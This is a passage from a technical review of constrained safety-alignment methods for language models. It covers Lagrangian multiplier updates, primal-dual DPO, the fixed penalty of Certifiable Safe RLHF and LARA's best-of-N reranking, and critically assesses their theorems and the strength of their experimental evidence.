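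A multiplier updated during training would eventually adjust to that violation, but one computed in advance stays fixed. One-shot training therefore removes one cause of oscillation, but also the feedback that corrects systematic errors.

A repeated version restores the feedback. As Li and colleagues describe it, *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) alternates between maximising the Lagrangian over the network's own parameters and taking a descent step on the multiplier. Suppose training in the two-response example always leaves the risky response's logit 0.42 too high, the error that produced the cost of 0.39. The repeated method would measure that cost and raise λ to about 1.02, where the network's cost is 0.3.

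The repeated version needs a policy trained close to the optimum for each multiplier step, which Li and colleagues say takes a lot of computation. It can also oscillate again if the multiplier's steps are too large, as the fully solved method does in the two-response example. A reasonable compromise would be to compute λ from the formula, train once, measure the network's cost on fresh prompts, and repeat only if the cost is too far from the limit.

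### Primal-dual DPO

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, still update the multiplier during training but replace the reinforcement learning step with a DPO-style one. According to Li and colleagues, the method optimises preferences separately on a reward dataset and a cost dataset and combines the two through the Lagrangian. Each policy step takes less compute and is more stable than a PPO step because it needs no freshly sampled responses.

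However, the policy still takes a limited number of steps towards a target that moves with the multiplier λ. Li and colleagues put primal-dual DPO in the same class as Safe RLHF, and say that methods in this class have no last-iterate guarantee even when the policy can be any distribution over responses. By their account, no theorem guarantees that the final network satisfies the constraint.

Other DPO-based methods do not update a multiplier during training. SACPO (Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Policy Optimization) tests several fixed multipliers, and SafeDPO relabels the preference pairs so that a response that violates the safety guidelines always counts as the worse one. Both are baselines in the experiments below.

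### A fixed penalty

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the multiplier's updates with a constant weight λ and trains the policy on

J_R(π) − λ · max(0, J_C(π) − d)

The penalty applies to the expected cost, so, unlike RePO's, it lets harmless answers offset harmful ones.

The paper argues for a fixed penalty on the grounds that Lagrangian methods guarantee safety and near-optimal reward "only on average", and that nobody can average the parameters of a large model. The first claim is true of Safe RLHF, which has no last-iterate guarantee, but not of Lagrangian methods in general. RPG-PD, OPG-PD and the dual descent method of Lu and colleagues are Lagrangian methods with last-iterate guarantees.

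The fixed penalty has no last-iterate theorem either. The paper's guarantee covers only an optimal solution of the penalised problem, which a training run may not reach. An optimal solution of the Lagrangian problem, the policy at the saddle point, also satisfies the constraint. The paper therefore compares the optimal policy under the fixed penalty with the policies the Lagrangian method produces during training.

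### How large the penalty must be

The theorem in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* states that if rewards have absolute value at most R_max and λ ≥ R_max/ε, the penalised optimum exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much as the best permitted policy. The proof assumes that the best permitted policy has a non-negative reward, but the bound on absolute value allows negative rewards.

A counterexample to the theorem has a safe response with reward −1 and cost 0, an unsafe response with reward 1 and cost 1, and a cost limit of 0. With λ = 1.5, always choosing the unsafe response scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while always choosing the safe one scores −1. The penalised optimum therefore exceeds the limit by 1. This is more than the theorem's bound of 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The proof holds if λ ≥ 2R_max/ε.

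Both versions set the penalty higher than necessary. As in the proof of the average-iterate bound, exceeding the limit by v can raise the reward by at most λ⋆v. Any weight above λ⋆ therefore makes every violation a net loss, and the penalised optimum satisfies the constraint exactly. In the bridge problem λ⋆ is 1, so λ = 2 is enough for zero violation, whereas the theorem uses λ = 100 to guarantee a violation of at most 0.01. Engineers do not know λ⋆, but the Slater condition gives an upper bound on it, and the one-shot formula can estimate it.

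### The kink at the limit

When cost is below the limit, the policy follows only the reward gradient. Once cost exceeds the limit, even slightly, the penalty adds the cost gradient at full weight λ. This abrupt change makes exact constraint satisfaction possible, but it also keeps the policy moving.

In the bridge problem, suppose the policy takes plain gradient steps on p with step size 0.01 and λ = 30. Each step raises p by 0.01 when p is below 1/2 and lowers it by 0.29 when p is above 1/2. Starting from 0.505, p drops to 0.215, climbs back over 29 steps and drops again. The policy exceeds the limit in one round out of 30, by 0.005, but its average reward is 0.36 instead of 0.5. With λ = 2, p would stay within about 0.01 of the limit.

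Sampling noise adds a hidden safety margin. A cost estimated from a batch sometimes exceeds the limit when the true cost is below it, and this switches on the penalty. For small steps, the policy in the bridge problem settles where λ times the probability that the penalty switches on equals λ⋆. With λ = 30, that probability is 1/30, which places the policy about 1.8 standard errors below the limit. Changing the batch size would therefore change how cautious the policy is.

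In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) test a method that they present as minimax but that is close to a fixed penalty. They update the multiplier several times before each policy step. If those updates found the best multiplier between 0 and a cap, the multiplier would equal the cap whenever the cost exceeded the limit and 0 whenever it was below, which is the penalty above with λ equal to the cap. Their theorem bounds an average over rounds and requires the objective to be strongly curved in the multiplier, but an ordinary Lagrangian is linear in it. They trained Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter model, and reported that the combined objective fell and then levelled off, which does not show whether the cost met its limit.

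### Testing the fixed penalty

The CS-RLHF experiments keep Safe RLHF's policy training set-up but use a fixed penalty and a new cost model, a version of Llama 2 trained on 2,500 responses that people labelled safe or unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* leaves separating the effects of these two changes to future work.

The choice of cost model matters a great deal in the paper's own data. Both cost models scored answers to the same 1,000 prompts:

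| Answers from | Rated safe by the new cost model | Rated safe by Safe RLHF's cost model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 786 | 94 |
| CS-RLHF | 898 | 230 |

Changing the cost model moves the count by more than 660, compared with 112 or 136 for changing the policy. Human reviewers confirmed 714 of the 786 Safe RLHF answers that the new model rated safe, which suggests that the older cost model flags many harmless answers. Yet when Peng and colleagues applied the released cost model to Beaver-v1 on other prompts, it rated over 90% of the responses safe. The two papers must have used very different prompts, different Safe RLHF models or different ways of applying the scores.

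On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. The new cost model, which was also used to train CS-RLHF, again determined which answers counted as safe.

Human comparisons on 1,172 prompts are stronger evidence. The table shows how often people judged each answer the more harmless.

| Opponent | CS-RLHF wins | Opponent wins | Ties |
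|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 677 | 455 | 40 |
| SACPO | 554 | 509 | 109 |
| P-SACPO, a variant | 127 | 97 | 948 |

The advantage over Safe RLHF is far too large to come from chance differences between prompts. Chance could explain the lead over SACPO, since a gap of 45 or more would arise in roughly one comparison in six if the two were equally harmless. SACPO also has no moving multiplier, so these results are compatible with a benefit from fixing the weight, but a better cost model could also explain them.

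In another test, many jailbreak answers remained unsafe when the penalty multiplier moved between 3 and 10, while a fixed weight of 30 made all the answers safe but much less helpful. Because the fixed weight was at least three times as large as the moving one, the difference could have come from fixing the weight, raising it, or both. In the main runs, the researchers picked a weight by trying several values, which is the manual tuning that the Lagrangian method was meant to replace.

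### LARA: a multiplier applied to finished answers

LARA, by Chittepu and colleagues, uses the dual function D without training a policy at all. It works as follows:

1. Sample 20 responses from the frozen model for each of 2,000 prompts, and score their reward and cost.
2. Find the λ that minimises D on these samples. Repeat this on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts and keep the 97.5th percentile, which errs on the side of safety.
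3. For each user's prompt, sample 20 responses and return the one with the highest r − λc.

The last step is called best-of-N sampling. The search in step 2 takes about two minutes for all the resamples, and λ then stays fixed, which prevents oscillation. The method shifts computation to deployment, where each answer requires generating 20 responses and computing two scores for each.

Chittepu and colleagues tested a range of limits on Llama 3.2-3B.

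| Cost limit d | Multiplier λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | |

The average cost follows the limit closely. The table also shows that the required multiplier can grow unevenly. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 raises the multiplier from 1.66 to 17.37. An ordinary multiplier with step size 0.1 would have to accumulate about 157 units of violation to increase that much, while an interval search needs only a few more evaluations of D.

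The lack of a solution at −5 is probably due more to the limit of 20 samples than to the model. The frozen model can generate almost any text, including safer responses, but reranking can only choose from the responses already sampled. Fine-tuning can make rare safe responses common, so it does not have this limit.

### What the LARA guarantee covers

λ has an exact meaning under π_λ, although Chittepu and colleagues present best-of-N, a different policy, as the case in which it has one. π_λ favours high scores gradually, whereas best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring of its N samples. In the two-response example, π_λ chooses the risky response 34% of the time at λ = 0.99 and 26% at λ = 1.01. Best-of-20 chooses it over 99.9% of the time at 0.99 and practically never at 1.01, so it brings back the jump that the KL penalty removed. Averaging over many prompts with varied scores smooths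 the jump, which is why the table above shows gradual changes.

They also prove a bound on the error in λ from a finite sample. One of its terms shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of responses per prompt, but the term's constant grows exponentially in 1/β. If rewards and costs are at most 1 in absolute value, λ is at most 1 and β = 0.1, bringing that term below 0.1 takes about 10⁷¹ responses per prompt. The evidence that 20 responses are enough therefore comes from the experiment, not the bound.

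Chittepu and colleagues describe λ as only a principled heuristic for methods that steer the model token by token. These methods can only approximate a token's effect on the final cost, because that effect depends on everything the model might write afterwards.

### Three judges of the same answers

The costs in the table above appear to come from the same cost model that selects the responses. This biases them downwards, because the responses with the lowest scores tend to be ones whose cost the model underestimates. For example, if 20 responses were equally harmful and the model's errors were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of the 20 scores would be about 1.9 below the true cost on average.

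Chittepu and colleagues therefore compared the methods on 1,024 test prompts using other judges: two 7-billion-parameter Beaver models and GPT-4o-mini. According to the Beaver models, best-of-20 with the computed multiplier of λ = 0.6 was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Without a cost penalty, best-of-20 was very harmful, and raising the multiplier to λ = 2 made it less helpful and only slightly safer. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods, according to both the Beaver models and GPT-4o-mini.

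GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-20, however, stayed nearly the same at λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues explain that the model tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into a single measure of quality. Its two ratings correlated at 0.73 across methods, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models.

This explanation is incomplete, because the same judge's harmlessness ratings rose steadily with the multiplier λ for CD-Q, a token-level method that learns to predict the final scores from a partial answer. Alternatively, reranking may select answers with features that the cost models score as safer but GPT-4o-mini does not. The Beaver judges are separate networks from LARA's cost model, but they come from the research group that produced that model's training data, so they may share some of its errors. Human ratings of the same answers would help decide between the explanations.

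### How strong the evidence is

The policies trained or steered in these experiments are small. They have between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, except for an 8-billion-parameter model in one check of LARA's calibration. Larger models may respond faster or slower to a change in the multiplier, so a step size that is stable at 7 billion parameters may not be stable at a larger scale.

The main comparisons also don't report how results vary across training seeds. The human ratings of CS-RLHF cover many prompts but, as reported, only one trained model per method. LARA's resampling measures uncertainty about the multiplier, but not about the fine-tuned baselines.

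These experiments provide the least evidence about intermediate checkpoints. Li and colleagues show most directly whether a language model settles or oscillates, by plotting reward and constraint scores during training, but the scores come from the training cost model and the baseline was deliberately unstable. The human and GPT evaluations elsewhere cover only one finished model per method. If the Safe RLHF baseline was oscillating, stopping it slightly earlier or later could have changed its ranking.

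Of these experiments, only CS-RLHF includes human ratings, and its new cost model makes the effect of the penalty hard to isolate. None of the experiments compares optimistic updates, a multiplier computed in advance and a fixed penalty under the same cost model and KL penalty. None tests the easiest remedies from the two-response example, a smaller multiplier step and alternating updates of the policy and multiplier.
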